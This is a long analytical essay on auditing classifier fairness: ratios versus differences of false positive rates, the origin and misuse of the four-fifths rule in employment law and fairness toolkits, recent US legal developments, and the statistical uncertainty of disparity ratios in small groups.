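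For a harmful flag, the false positive rate is a better basis for a ratio than the true negative rate, because the four-fifths threshold is far too easy to pass with true negative rates. If no group has a false positive rate above 20%, every group's true negative rate is at least 80%, so the ratio between any two groups' true negative rates cannot fall below 0.8. A classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of one group and nobody in another would therefore pass. Whichever rate an analyst picks, *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* advises using the same one for both options in a comparison, because relative inequality depends on whether one counts the presence of a condition or its absence.

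*Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) describes a COMPAS audit that dropped the ratio because its value changes when the two rates are swapped. African-American defendants had passed the ratio test of selection rates but failed the tests based on differences. The ratio test assumed that a flag was an advantage, so it counted a higher rate of flags as better treatment. Always dividing the smaller rate by the larger makes the order irrelevant, but the ratio still changes if it compares the shares of people who were not flagged instead of those who were.

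### Why the ratio worsens as flags become rarer

James Scanlan, a lawyer, has argued since 1987 that these reversals follow a pattern. He writes in *Measuring Health and Healthcare Disparities* (2013) that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative gap between groups in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative gap in avoiding it.

Scanlan's illustration uses two groups whose test scores follow bell curves, with averages half a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Only the pass mark changes. The same set-up applies to the risk scores of honest claimants. Each row of the table below uses a stricter cut-off for the same classifier and the same people.

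| FPR, lower-scoring group | FPR, higher-scoring group | Difference | FPR ratio | Ratio of people left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91.0% | 11.0 points | 0.879 | 0.449 |
| 50% | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 0.723 | 0.617 |
| 20% | 36.6% | 16.6 points | 0.546 | 0.792 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 7.6 points | 0.396 | 0.920 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.4 points | 0.295 | 0.976 |

As the agency flags fewer people, the FPR ratio steadily worsens and the ratio of people not flagged improves. The difference in FPR grows and then shrinks, peaking when the cut-off is midway between the two groups' averages. An agency could therefore improve any of the three measures just by moving its cut-off.

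Scanlan says only that outcomes "tend" to behave like this, and other changes can overwhelm the pattern. The pattern also appears in real data. Schield, in *Statistical Literacy*, describes how schools in St Paul, Minnesota, narrowed the list of behaviour that could lead to suspension, partly to reduce a racial disparity. Suspension rates fell for both Black and white students, but the ratio between them rose from 6.2 to 7.6. The Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* describes a similar problem for mortgage lenders. American regulators urged them to relax their criteria to help minority applicants, then monitored them by comparing rejection rates, whose ratio tends to rise when criteria are relaxed.

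Scanlan's conclusion is that a sound measure should stay the same when only the cut-off changes. According to Schield, Scanlan has recommended one known as probit d′, while acknowledging its limitations. It assumes bell-curve scores and works backwards from the two rates to the distance between the groups' averages, which is 0.5 in every row of the table. For the fraud check it gives 0.69 at the 40% cut-off and 0.70 at the 70% cut-off, so by this measure the agency's change did almost nothing to the disparity. (The invented scores take only three values, so the bell curve is a rough fit.)

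That is useful to know about the classifier, because it suggests that the underlying scores separate the honest members of the two groups as much as before. But it is a poor description of what happened to the claimants, because the number of honest people in group B who faced an investigation fell from 270 to 90 after the change.

### The same dispute in health research

Epidemiologists have argued about this choice for longer than auditors of algorithms have, because death rates keep falling and the two measures of inequality often move in opposite directions. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compares deaths from prostate cancer among Black and white American men between 1990 and 2005. The difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, a drop of 26%. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2.18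 to 2.38, so the relative gap widened by 16%. Several studies had reported only the ratio and concluded that inequality was growing.

Harper and colleagues extend the example to a hypothetical treatment that cuts the rates to 2.2 deaths per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would be slightly higher than in 1990, although hardly anyone in either group would be dying of the disease. They argue that relying on the ratio alone amounts to a strict egalitarian judgment that equality matters in itself, whatever happens to the people in each group. The difference can reflect the gains in both groups.

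Their other example runs in the opposite direction. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among less educated American men and from 8.6% to 17.1% among more educated men. The ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41, while the difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 points. As with the random fraud checks, the ratio improved because the rates got worse for every group.

Harper and colleagues report a reply from defenders of relative measures. When rates are falling for everyone, a shrinking relative gap means that the worse-off group's rate is falling proportionally faster, so the absolute gap must shrink too. This argument about health parallels Yeh and colleagues' point that the ratio is the more demanding test.

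Scanlan denies that the choice between ratio and difference is a value judgment, and holds that there is one correct answer to whether the forces driving two groups apart have grown stronger. This seems right about causes, but an auditor also wants to know about burdens. *On the Choice of Absolute or Relative Inequality Measures* (Asada 2010) raises a different objection, that someone who cares only about inequality within one population can reasonably use either measure, so choosing the difference does not commit them to caring about anything else. Asada also argues that in nearly all real comparisons between populations, the level of each group's rate influences the result under both measures.

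### Requiring both a ratio and a difference

Some auditors use both measures and act only if a gap is large on each. SolasAI's test of practical significance works this way if the user sets a minimum difference as well as a ratio threshold. In the toolkit's example, 1% of Black applicants and 2.5% of white applicants receive offers. The ratio of 0.4 would fail the threshold, but the difference of 1.5 percentage points is below the user's minimum of 2, so the program does not report the disparity.

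A floor like this stops an auditor from pursuing large relative gaps between tiny rates. But it also exempts any classifier whose false positive rates are all below the floor, which may include the largest systems. HMRC's travel-data checks wrongly flagged around 0.2% of eligible families. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate had been 0.1% for half of the 6.9 million families and 0.3% for the other half. The ratio would be 0.33 but the difference only 0.2 points, so a two-point floor would exempt the checks. About 10,350 families would be wrongly flagged in the worse-off half, against 3,450 in the other.

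A rule that requires both the ratio and the difference to breach their limits can also miss large differences when both rates are high. Rates of 70% and 85% are 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.824, so the rule would not flag them if its ratio threshold were 0.8. An auditor worried about missing harm could instead investigate when either limit is breached, though this would produce more false alarms.

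### Matching the measure to the harm

The difference is the natural choice for working out how many people a disparity affects. Multiplying it by the number of honest people in the worse-off group gives the number of wrong flags that group would have avoided at the other group's rate. At the 70% cut-off, that is 10.4% of 630, or about 66 people, compared with about 149 at the 40% cut-off. An agency needs this number to choose between two systems or decide how much to spend on fixing one.

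The ratio is more useful when wrong flags are rare and each one is serious, as with wrongful arrests. The difference between two small rates always looks negligible, and a group that suffers most of the wrongful arrests has a grievance even if each member's risk is small. A ratio can also alert an auditor to a problem while a system is still small and has harmed few people.

If a system adds one day to a payment, as DWP's usually does, the number of people delayed probably matters more than the ratio. If a system stops a family's income, an auditor has reason to examine both closely. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that reviews of health inequality measurement typically recommend reporting both ratios and differences. Publishing each group's false positive rate, with the number of actual negatives behind it, is better still, because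 readers can then calculate either measure.

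## Where the four-fifths threshold came from and how it reached error rates

Judging a ratio of false positive rates requires a threshold below which the gap counts as a problem. Most fairness toolkits suggest 0.8. The number comes from American employment law of the 1970s, where it applied to hiring rates, not false positive rates, and helped overstretched agencies choose which employers to look at.

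### A compromise between 70% and 90%

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers at the time screened applicants with written tests, which often excluded Black applicants at a higher rate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that such screening could break the law even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of the ruling. Lawyers call the unequal effect of such requirements "disparate impact" or "adverse impact".

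Officials then needed a way to tell when a gap in hiring rates was big enough to matter. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, could trace the four-fifths rule back no further than guidance from California in 1972. They found no official explanation of why the state chose that number, but they quote an account from a 2006 handbook for practitioners. According to the handbook, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not run one on every case. They also disagreed about the threshold, with one camp favouring 70% and the other 90%, so they settled on 80%. An employer who met that threshold would not face a statistical test.

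That account is anecdotal, but if it is right, the number was not based on evidence about discrimination. The choice of threshold matters most for moderate gaps. The ratio of false positive rates was 0.52 for COMPAS under the broader definition of a flag and 0.589 for Amsterdam's original model, so both systems would fail at either 70% or 90%. But three groups with rates of 10%, 12% and 14% have a ratio of 0.714, which passes at 70% and fails at 90%.

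A federal contracting office adopted the four-fifths rule in a 1974 memo as a trigger for closer scrutiny. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice put it into their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, at 29 CFR 1607.4(D). The agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, and generally do not when it is above 80%. If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.74, which the agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact.

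An employer whose procedure had an adverse impact had to produce a validity study, meaning evidence that the procedure picks out people who can do the job. These studies could be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 pieces of documentation that the Guidelines treat as essential for one kind of study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. An employer with no adverse impact did not need a study, so employers had a strong reason to stay above 0.8.

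The same passage contains exceptions in both directions, which Raghavan and Kim describe in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. A gap smaller than a fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The agencies also said that the Guidelines did not apply to resolving individual complaints.

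In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies described the rule as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, "not intended as a legal definition". They had reason to be selective, since the EEOC was then handling up to 80,000 investigations a year by one estimate. Its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, said in a 1978 interview that the cases with the most money at stake needed to come first.

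### Neither necessary nor sufficient in court

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three stages. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice screens out a protected group disproportionately, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well. The four-fifths rule applies only to the first stage, and judges may ignore it even there.

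In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it had been no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". Federal appeals courts have expressed similar doubts. The Third Circuit wrote in 2010 that the rule had not been particularly persuasive, at least as a requirement for plaintiffs, and the First Circuit wrote in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that courts should not treat it as generally decisive.

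In *Jones*, the Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs. About 1.3% of the tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of those on white officers and cadets. Nearly everyone passed, so the ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99, far above four-fifths. But Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail, and they could lose their jobs for failing. The court held that the officers had made out a prima facie case because the difference was statistically significant.

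A ratio below 0.8 can be enough for a prima facie case, but courts have often found it insufficient when there were few applicants, since chance alone can then produce a large gap. A ratio above 0.8 does not protect the employer, as a federal court in Iowa confirmed in 2021. Judges generally prefer tests of statistical significance, which are much easier to run now than in 1972.

Other areas of American civil rights law never adopted the rule. The Justice Department warned in its manual on Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, that the rule does not suit every disparity, even in employment. According to Watkins and Chen, the fair lending regulations do not mention the rule when they discuss disparate impact, and the successor to the office behind the 1974 memo had dropped it from its compliance manual. The EEOC itself repeated in 2023, in advice on hiring algorithms, that the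 rule is not always appropriate and does not replace a significance test.

### From hiring rates to any data set

Computer scientists took up the four-fifths threshold as lawyers were losing interest in it. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Michael Feldman and colleagues defined disparate impact as a property of a data set. A data set has disparate impact if the share of the minority group with the outcome "yes", divided by the same share for the majority group, is 0.8 or less. The outcome could be a job offer, a loan or any other yes-or-no decision.

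Watkins and Chen compare this definition with the 1978 wording phrase by phrase and find that the meaning has changed. The agencies would "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence, but the definition equates it with disparate impact, which removes the exceptions and the employer's chance to justify the practice. The definition also replaces race, sex and ethnic group with any attribute that has two values, so an analyst with five racial groups has to merge four of them. Finally, it puts the majority group in the denominator, whereas the Guidelines use whichever group has the highest rate.

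Changing the denominator can reverse a result. Suppose a firm hires 50% of majority applicants and 80% of minority applicants. Under the Guidelines, the majority's rate is 0.625 of the highest rate, which is evidence of adverse impact against the majority. Under the 2015 formula, the ratio is 1.6, so there is no disparate impact.

Feldman and colleagues were more careful than many people who later used their formula. They wrote that they had picked the four-fifths value for "notational convenience only", as Watkins and Chen acknowledge.

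The symmetric band from 0.8 to 1.25 avoids this problem, because it makes no difference which group is in the denominator. (Watkins and Chen's formula gives the band's upper limit as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5, but it should be 1/0.8, or 1.25.) Watkins and Chen consider the band's legal significance unclear, because it treats a gap that disfavours the majority as seriously as one that disfavours the minority. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally, which would support testing in both directions, though the Office does not discuss any band.

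The last step was to extend the threshold from outcomes to errors. Aequitas, a toolkit by Saleiro and colleagues, computes a set of rates for each group, and its documentation applies the same limits to all of them. According to its example report, "any disparity measure between 0.8 and 1.25 will be deemed fair", in line with the 80 percent rule for disparate impact. For example, a group's false positive rate passes if it is between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. The R package fairmodels also applies 0.8 and its inverse by default to five measures, including selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates.

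| Version | Rate compared | Denominator | Meaning of a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Selection rate in employment | Group with the highest rate | Agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions |
| Feldman and colleagues (2015) | Share of "yes" outcomes in any data set | Majority group | The data set has disparate impact |
| Symmetric band | Share of "yes" outcomes | Either group | The test fails, as it does above 1.25 |
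| Aequitas | Any group rate, including the FPR | Reference group | The audit fails, as it does above 1.25 |

Thresholds like these are now the norm in fairness software. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven tools in early 2022, and all but Fairlearn suggested 80%. Fairlearn also avoids the name "disparate impact". The documentation for Audit-AI, another of the seven, wrongly described the ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. A tutorial for AIF360 applied the band to data on medical spending, which is unrelated to employment.

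Watkins and Chen are concerned about scale because the toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads between them. But well over half of those were of Fairlearn, the toolkit that does not suggest a threshold. The open-source toolkits that did suggest one had about 284,000. Leaving the threshold out does not always stop people from using it, either. Watkins and Chen describe a data scientist who found none in Fairlearn, looked one up in AIF360 and used 80% anyway.

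A paper on the workflow of H2O.ai, a machine learning company, acknowledges that it is unclear whether the 80% threshold is directly relevant to measures other than the ratio of selection rates.

### When the rate measures a harm

The Guidelines were about getting a job, a promotion or some other opportunity, so the group with the highest rate was the best treated. In a fraud check, the group with the highest false positive rate is the worst treated, so the original wording can find adverse impact against the better-treated group. In the invented fraud check, the false positive rates are 19.2% in group A and 42.9% in group B. Four-fifths of the highest rate is 34.3%, and group A's rate is below that, so a literal reading would find adverse impact against group A, even though its honest members are less than half as likely as group B's to face an investigation.

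The sensible way to apply the four-fifths threshold to false positive rates is to compare each group with the one that has the lowest rate and allow it up to 1.25 times that rate. This gives the same verdict as dividing the lowest rate by the highest and requiring at least 0.8, because 1/0.8 is 1.25. The arithmetic still works when the rate measures a harm instead of a benefit, but the reasons for choosing 0.8 no longer apply.

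In employment law, a ratio below 0.8 leads to an inquiry in which the employer can explain the gap, for example by showing that more applicants from one group had the necessary licence. The 20% margin spares employers from having to explain fairly small gaps. A toolkit that applies 0.8 to false positive rates issues a pass or a fail with no inquiry. The usual explanation for a hiring gap, a difference in qualifications, is also unavailable, since false positives are by definition people who did not deserve the flag. There may be other explanations, but a higher rate of guilt in one group cannot directly explain why its innocent members were flagged.

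A margin that suits hiring may be too generous for wrong accusations. If an agency wrongly flags 10% of honest people in one group and 12.5% in another, the ratio is exactly 0.8. With 1,000 honest people in each group, 25 more people are wrongly flagged in the second group than in the first. Most people would probably accept that difference if a flag delayed a payment by a day. If a flag led to an arrest, it is hard to see why the second group should accept it, and nothing in the history of the four-fifths rule addresses that question.

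The rule is also stricter for rare outcomes, because ratios tend to worsen as an outcome becomes rarer. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer who hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. False positive rates are usually low, like the first employer's hiring rates, so a threshold of 0.8 will often be much harder to meet for false positives than for hiring and does not represent the same level of tolerance in both.

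Passing the four-fifths test on one rate also does not show whether the other rate would pass. In Rodolfa and colleagues' jail example, the ratio of selection rates is 1, but the ratio of false positive rates is 0.011.

### The case for a fixed number

An audit has to allow some margin, because two groups almost never have exactly equal rates and an auditor who treated every difference as a failure would fail nearly every classifier. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, and that the Guidelines therefore bring race into nearly every hiring decision. But the four-fifths passage limits this effect, since the agencies generally disregard gaps smaller than a fifth of the higher rate.

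A fixed number is also simple. The Californian drafters wanted something that staff without statistical training could calculate, and many people who audit algorithms today lack that training too. If the number is known in advance, an auditor cannot choose a lenient one after seeing the results. A shared convention also lets a regulator compare reports from different companies, although ratios at very different base levels are only loosely comparable, as the two employers above show.

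Raghavan and Kim accept that a legal test based on selection rates can also do good. Often several models are about equally accurate but differ in how unequally they treat groups, and the test encourages firms to look for the less unequal ones. Another advantage they see is that selection rates can be calculated without knowing the truth about each person. If a company's past managers were prejudiced, its records of who was a good employee will be biased, and any measure that relies on those records may miss the discrimination.

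This last advantage is one of the best reasons for using the original test, but it disappears when the same arbitrary threshold is applied to false positive rates, because those rates depend on records of who was an actual negative. If an agency's investigators have wrongly labelled honest members of one group as fraudsters, the agency could pass a 0.8 test on its false positive rates partly because of those errors.

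### The case against it

Watkins and Chen first object to toolkits that label a ratio "disparate impact", because the label encourages users to think they have carried out a legal analysis. A lawyer would still have to choose the right comparison population, establish what caused the gap, and consider the employer's defence. Watkins and Chen worry that firms will treat a score above 0.8 as proof of compliance, though such a score is cheaper to achieve than a reduction in discrimination and easier to manipulate. They also criticise software that edits the data until the ratio passes, since a court or regulator would first want to know why the gap arose.

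Their evidence is stronger on what the toolkits' documentation contains than on its effects. They acknowledge that they have no data on how toolkits that emphasise the rule affect people, and that they cannot easily establish that the 2015 formula caused its spread. A defender of the threshold could also reply that most users of these toolkits are not in court. A Dutch city auditing a welfare model has no duty under Title VII, and can adopt 0.8 as a convention without claiming that it has legal force. That is a fair reply to the complaint about legal confusion, but without the law the number loses its only source of authority, and the city has to justify it on other grounds.

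Fairlearn's user guide calls the four-fifths rule "often misapplied" and criticizes the use of this American employment guidance in settings where it has no standing. Fairlearn still calculates the ratio, but the guide objects to treating a value above 0.8 as proof of fairness.

Raghavan and Kim are more concerned with what happens when developers aim for the threshold. The agencies applied it to decisions that an employer had already made about real applicants. A developer who uses it in training instructs the software to find the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8, using anything in the data that helps. A human designer might reject a test that relied heavily on where candidates went to college, but an automatic search will use that information if it helps, unless the developer thought to forbid it.

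Companies that do not automate the process often do something similar by hand. They build a model, compare selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to any significant gap, and repeat until the model passes. Raghavan and Kim accept that this may be a good-faith effort, but point out that it also makes a lawsuit harder to bring, whether or not the model is fair.

A model can pass a test of selection rates for reasons unrelated to fairness. One that selects people at random from both groups passes any such test, despite being useless. It also has equal false positive rates, because it flags the same share of honest people in each group. A company can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, which raises the group's selection rate in the audit but changes nothing for real applicants. It can also pick a cut-off at which the two groups have similar selection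 rates, even though the scores rank one group well below the other. If a recruiter later selects people in order of score, that group will still be selected less often.

Even an honest result applies only to the people tested. A model that passes with applicants in New York City may fail with applicants in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A vendor who sells one model to many employers therefore can't truthfully promise that it "passes the four-fifths rule".

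These criticisms apply at least as strongly to false positive rates. Adding random checks to the invented fraud check raised the ratio from 0.269 to 0.817 by investigating 387 more honest people, and nothing would stop a program designed only to reach 0.8 from doing the same. The data problem is also more serious, because an auditor needs a representative sample of honest people, not just of applicants.

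Raghavan and Kim consider comparisons of selection rates a reasonable starting point in court, provided that judges do not apply them rigidly. For audits before a system goes live, they recommend adding measures that use the true outcomes in the training data, such as whether a score means the same thing in each group and whether it is equally accurate for each. Developers usually have those outcomes, while a regulator who examines the system later will not know how the rejected candidates would have performed.

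A threshold is better used as the agencies originally intended, as a prompt to investigate. An auditor of false positive rates could still set one in advance, but would need to base it on how much harm a wrong flag does and how many people it would affect. A ratio that fails the threshold should lead to an explanation and possibly a change, and the auditor should keep investigating a passing ratio if the remaining gap does a lot of harm. The auditor also needs to check whether the gap could be due to chance, which the 0.8 threshold cannot show.

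### The law in December 2026

While software developers were spreading the four-fifths rule, the American government turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind it. Executive Order 14281 (2025) rejected disparate impact liability to the extent that it creates a near-insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the doctrine was constitutional as her agency applied it. On June 9 the department announced that its Office of Legal Counsel had concluded it was not.

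The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the EEOC's approach punishes employers for unequal results without regard to their likely intent, and so pushes them to make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. That dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2009. In the office's view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Employers would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

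The opinion declares the Guidelines' rules on validity studies unlawful, along with separate EEOC rules on affirmative action. It does not discuss the four-fifths passage, and it describes the Guidelines as still in effect. But a low hiring ratio matters to an employer mainly because it leads to a validity study, so the threshold would lose most of its effect if the agencies stopped requiring one. The opinion supports very different laws from Raghavan and Kim, but it raises a similar concern that people who face a numerical trigger will adjust their results to avoid it.

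The opinion does not change the statute, and according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), it does not eliminate private claims or claims under state law. An employee can therefore still sue over a hiring algorithm and offer statistics as evidence, although the federal government is much less likely to help.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines themselves. According to the employment law firm Ogletree, one item on the agency's regulatory agenda would rescind the interpretive portions of the Guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On the agency's timetable, the Guidelines would still be in force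 in early December 2026.

Supporters of the doctrine think this is a bad time to weaken it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that civil rights law is one of the few existing tools for holding anyone accountable when automated systems turn away qualified people. Her *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) focuses on whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, the question that comes after the four-fifths calculation.

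On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). A group of parents alleges that the admissions policy, which doesn't mention race, is designed to reduce the number of Asian American students. The docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) shows that the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled on February 3. It upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because Asian American students were still not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants. The parents' lawyers argue that this comparison is not enough.

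The justices will consider whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case could have implications for employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, though it does not concern hiring or the four-fifths rule. Unlike disparate impact plaintiffs, the parents want to win without relying on a statistical gap.

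New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, comes closest to requiring the calculation in the Guidelines. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The city does not set a minimum for this ratio or require auditors to compare false positive rates, and a low ratio does not oblige the employer to stop using the tool. Raghavan and Kim observe that because standards for audits are still unsettled, some people have used the four-fifths threshold to measure compliance.

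The European Union's AI Act does not set a numerical limit on disparities between groups either. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and in decisions about welfare benefits, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU's older equal treatment directives prohibit neutral rules that put people of a particular ethnic origin or sex at a "particular disadvantage" without good justification, but they do not define that disadvantage as a percentage.

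## When the ratio reflects chance

A worked example in Fairlearn's documentation has 18 people in three groups and an FPR ratio of 0.0, the worst possible value. Only six of the 18 are actual negatives.

| Group | People | Actual negatives | Wrongly flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| b | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| c | 8 | 3 | 2 | 66.7% |

Group b has the lowest rate because the classifier correctly left one person unflagged. If it had flagged that person, group b's rate would be 100% and the ratio would be 0.667. The data are invented to show how the functions work, but one person's result can also distort the ratio in a real audit with small groups.

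The example also prints the size of each group. Group b has six members, but five of them are actual positives, who don't affect the FPR. To judge how far to trust an FPR, an auditor has to count the actual negatives.

Chance affects the ratio through which people happen to be in the data. The classifier itself normally adds no noise, because it gives the same person the same score every time, a point Huang and Hooker (2026) make about insurance pricing algorithms in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. An agency that knows the truth about all of last year's claimants knows last year's ratio exactly, but it usually wants to know how the classifier treats claimants in general, including next year's.

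### What a zero does

If one group has no false positives and another has some, the lowest rate divided by the highest is 0, whether the highest rate is 1% or 100% and whether the group with no false positives has one actual negative or 10,000. The highest rate divided by the lowest is undefined because the denominator is zero.

Small groups often have no false positives by chance. If the true FPR is 10%, a group of 10 honest people has a 35% chance of getting no wrong flags, and a group of 30 has a 4% chance. If the true FPR is 1%, even a group of 100 has a 37% chance. As a rough rule, when none of n honest people is flagged, the true FPR could still be as high as 3/n.

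Statisticians sometimes avoid a zero rate by adding a small amount to every count, but the ratio then depends on the amount. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0 of 20 people in one group and 10 of 100 in another. Adding 0.5 to the flagged and unflagged counts in each group gives a ratio of 0.23, and adding 1 gives 0.42.

Showing how uncertain each rate is gives more information. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for checking models on many small subgroups, attaches a confidence interval to every result. For proportions it uses the Wilson interval, which still works when the count is zero. In Fairlearn's example, the 95% Wilson intervals are 34% to 100% for group a, 0% to 79% for group b and 21% to 94% for group c, so the data are compatible with both equal rates and very large differences.

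### A confidence interval for the ratio

An auditor can also calculate an interval for the ratio itself. If a group has n actual negatives and a true FPR of p, the measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because halving and doubling are then equally far from parity. A small error in a rate changes its logarithm by that error divided by the rate, so the variance of the logarithm is about (1 − p)/(np). With x wrong flags, the estimate of this is 1/x − 1/n. The variances of two separate groups add up, which gives the standard error of the log ratio:

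SE = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × SE) gives the ends of a 95% interval. In the invented fraud check, the standard error is 0.087, so the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.53. The table shows this result and the results for the same rates in smaller samples.

| Wrongly flagged, A | Wrongly flagged, B | Ratio (A ÷ B) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 780 | 270 of 630 | 0.449 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
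| 15 of 78 | 27 of 63 | 0.449 | 0.26 to 0.77 |
| 5 of 26 | 9 of 21 | 0.449 | 0.18 to 1.14 |

With 47 honest people, the data cannot rule out that group A is worse off.

When rates are low, 1/n is tiny compared with 1/x, so the ratio's precision depends mainly on the number of wrong flags. Raising the fraud check's cut-off to 70% cuts the wrong flags from 420 to 120, while the number of honest people stays at 1,410. The interval then runs from 0.18 to 0.40, so its upper end is 2.2 times its lower end, compared with 1.4 times before.

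### How often a fair classifier fails

Suppose a classifier has a true FPR of 10% in both of two groups, and an auditor tests it on 200 actual negatives from each. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.3, while a ratio of 0.8 is 0.22 from parity on the log scale. By the normal approximation, the ratio of the lower measured FPR to the higher falls below 0.8 about 46% of the time, so the classifier would fail the four-fifths threshold in nearly half of such audits.

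Two groups with the same true false positive rate (FPR) can fail the four-fifths threshold by chance. If the true FPR is 10% and each group has 1,000 actual negatives, this happens about 10% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes roughly 1,400 actual negatives per group, or roughly 15,000 if the true FPR is 1%. Both sample sizes produce about 150 wrong flags per group.

An unfair classifier can also pass by chance when samples are small. If two groups' true false positive rates are 10% and 14%, the true ratio is 0.714, but with 200 actual negatives per group, the measured ratio falls between 0.8 and 1.25 about a third of the time.

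### Why the highest and lowest rates exaggerate

Chance lowers the measured ratio more when an audit covers many groups. The highest measured rate is usually above that group's true rate, and the lowest is usually below its group's true rate, so both errors lower the ratio. If every group has a true FPR of 10% and 200 actual negatives, the true ratio is 1, but the measured ratio averages about 0.8 with two groups, 0.5 with ten and 0.4 with forty.

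Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six ways of summarizing the gaps between groups, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and set the groups' true performance at evenly spaced values between a lower bound and 90%. They then drew random results for each person and compared the measured gap with the true one, averaging over 1,000 runs.

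All six summaries overstated the gap, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A company could compare a model across 15 age bands and 40 languages and conclude that it treats languages less equally than age bands, even if the true spread is the same for both. It might then give up accuracy to fix a disparity that does not exist.

Their correction uses the variance of the group rates because the size of its error is known. On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. An auditor can estimate this sampling variance from each group's rate and size, then subtract it from the measured variance.

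Calculating an interval for the corrected figure is harder. The usual method is bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws people at random from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the figure each time. Each new sample contains noise from both the original data and the redrawing, so Lum and colleagues subtract both in their "double-corrected" estimator.

The simulations used 5,000 people in 100 groups. When all the groups had the same true performance, the 95% intervals from the uncorrected and single-corrected variances never contained the true value in 1,000 runs, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When true performance varied between groups, the double-corrected intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for the uncorrected intervals.

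The correction also changed a result on real data. The researchers trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The test data were 86% white, and the smallest of eight age bands held 0.1% of the people. Based on the uncorrected intervals, the model's true positive rate appeared to vary by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero variation.

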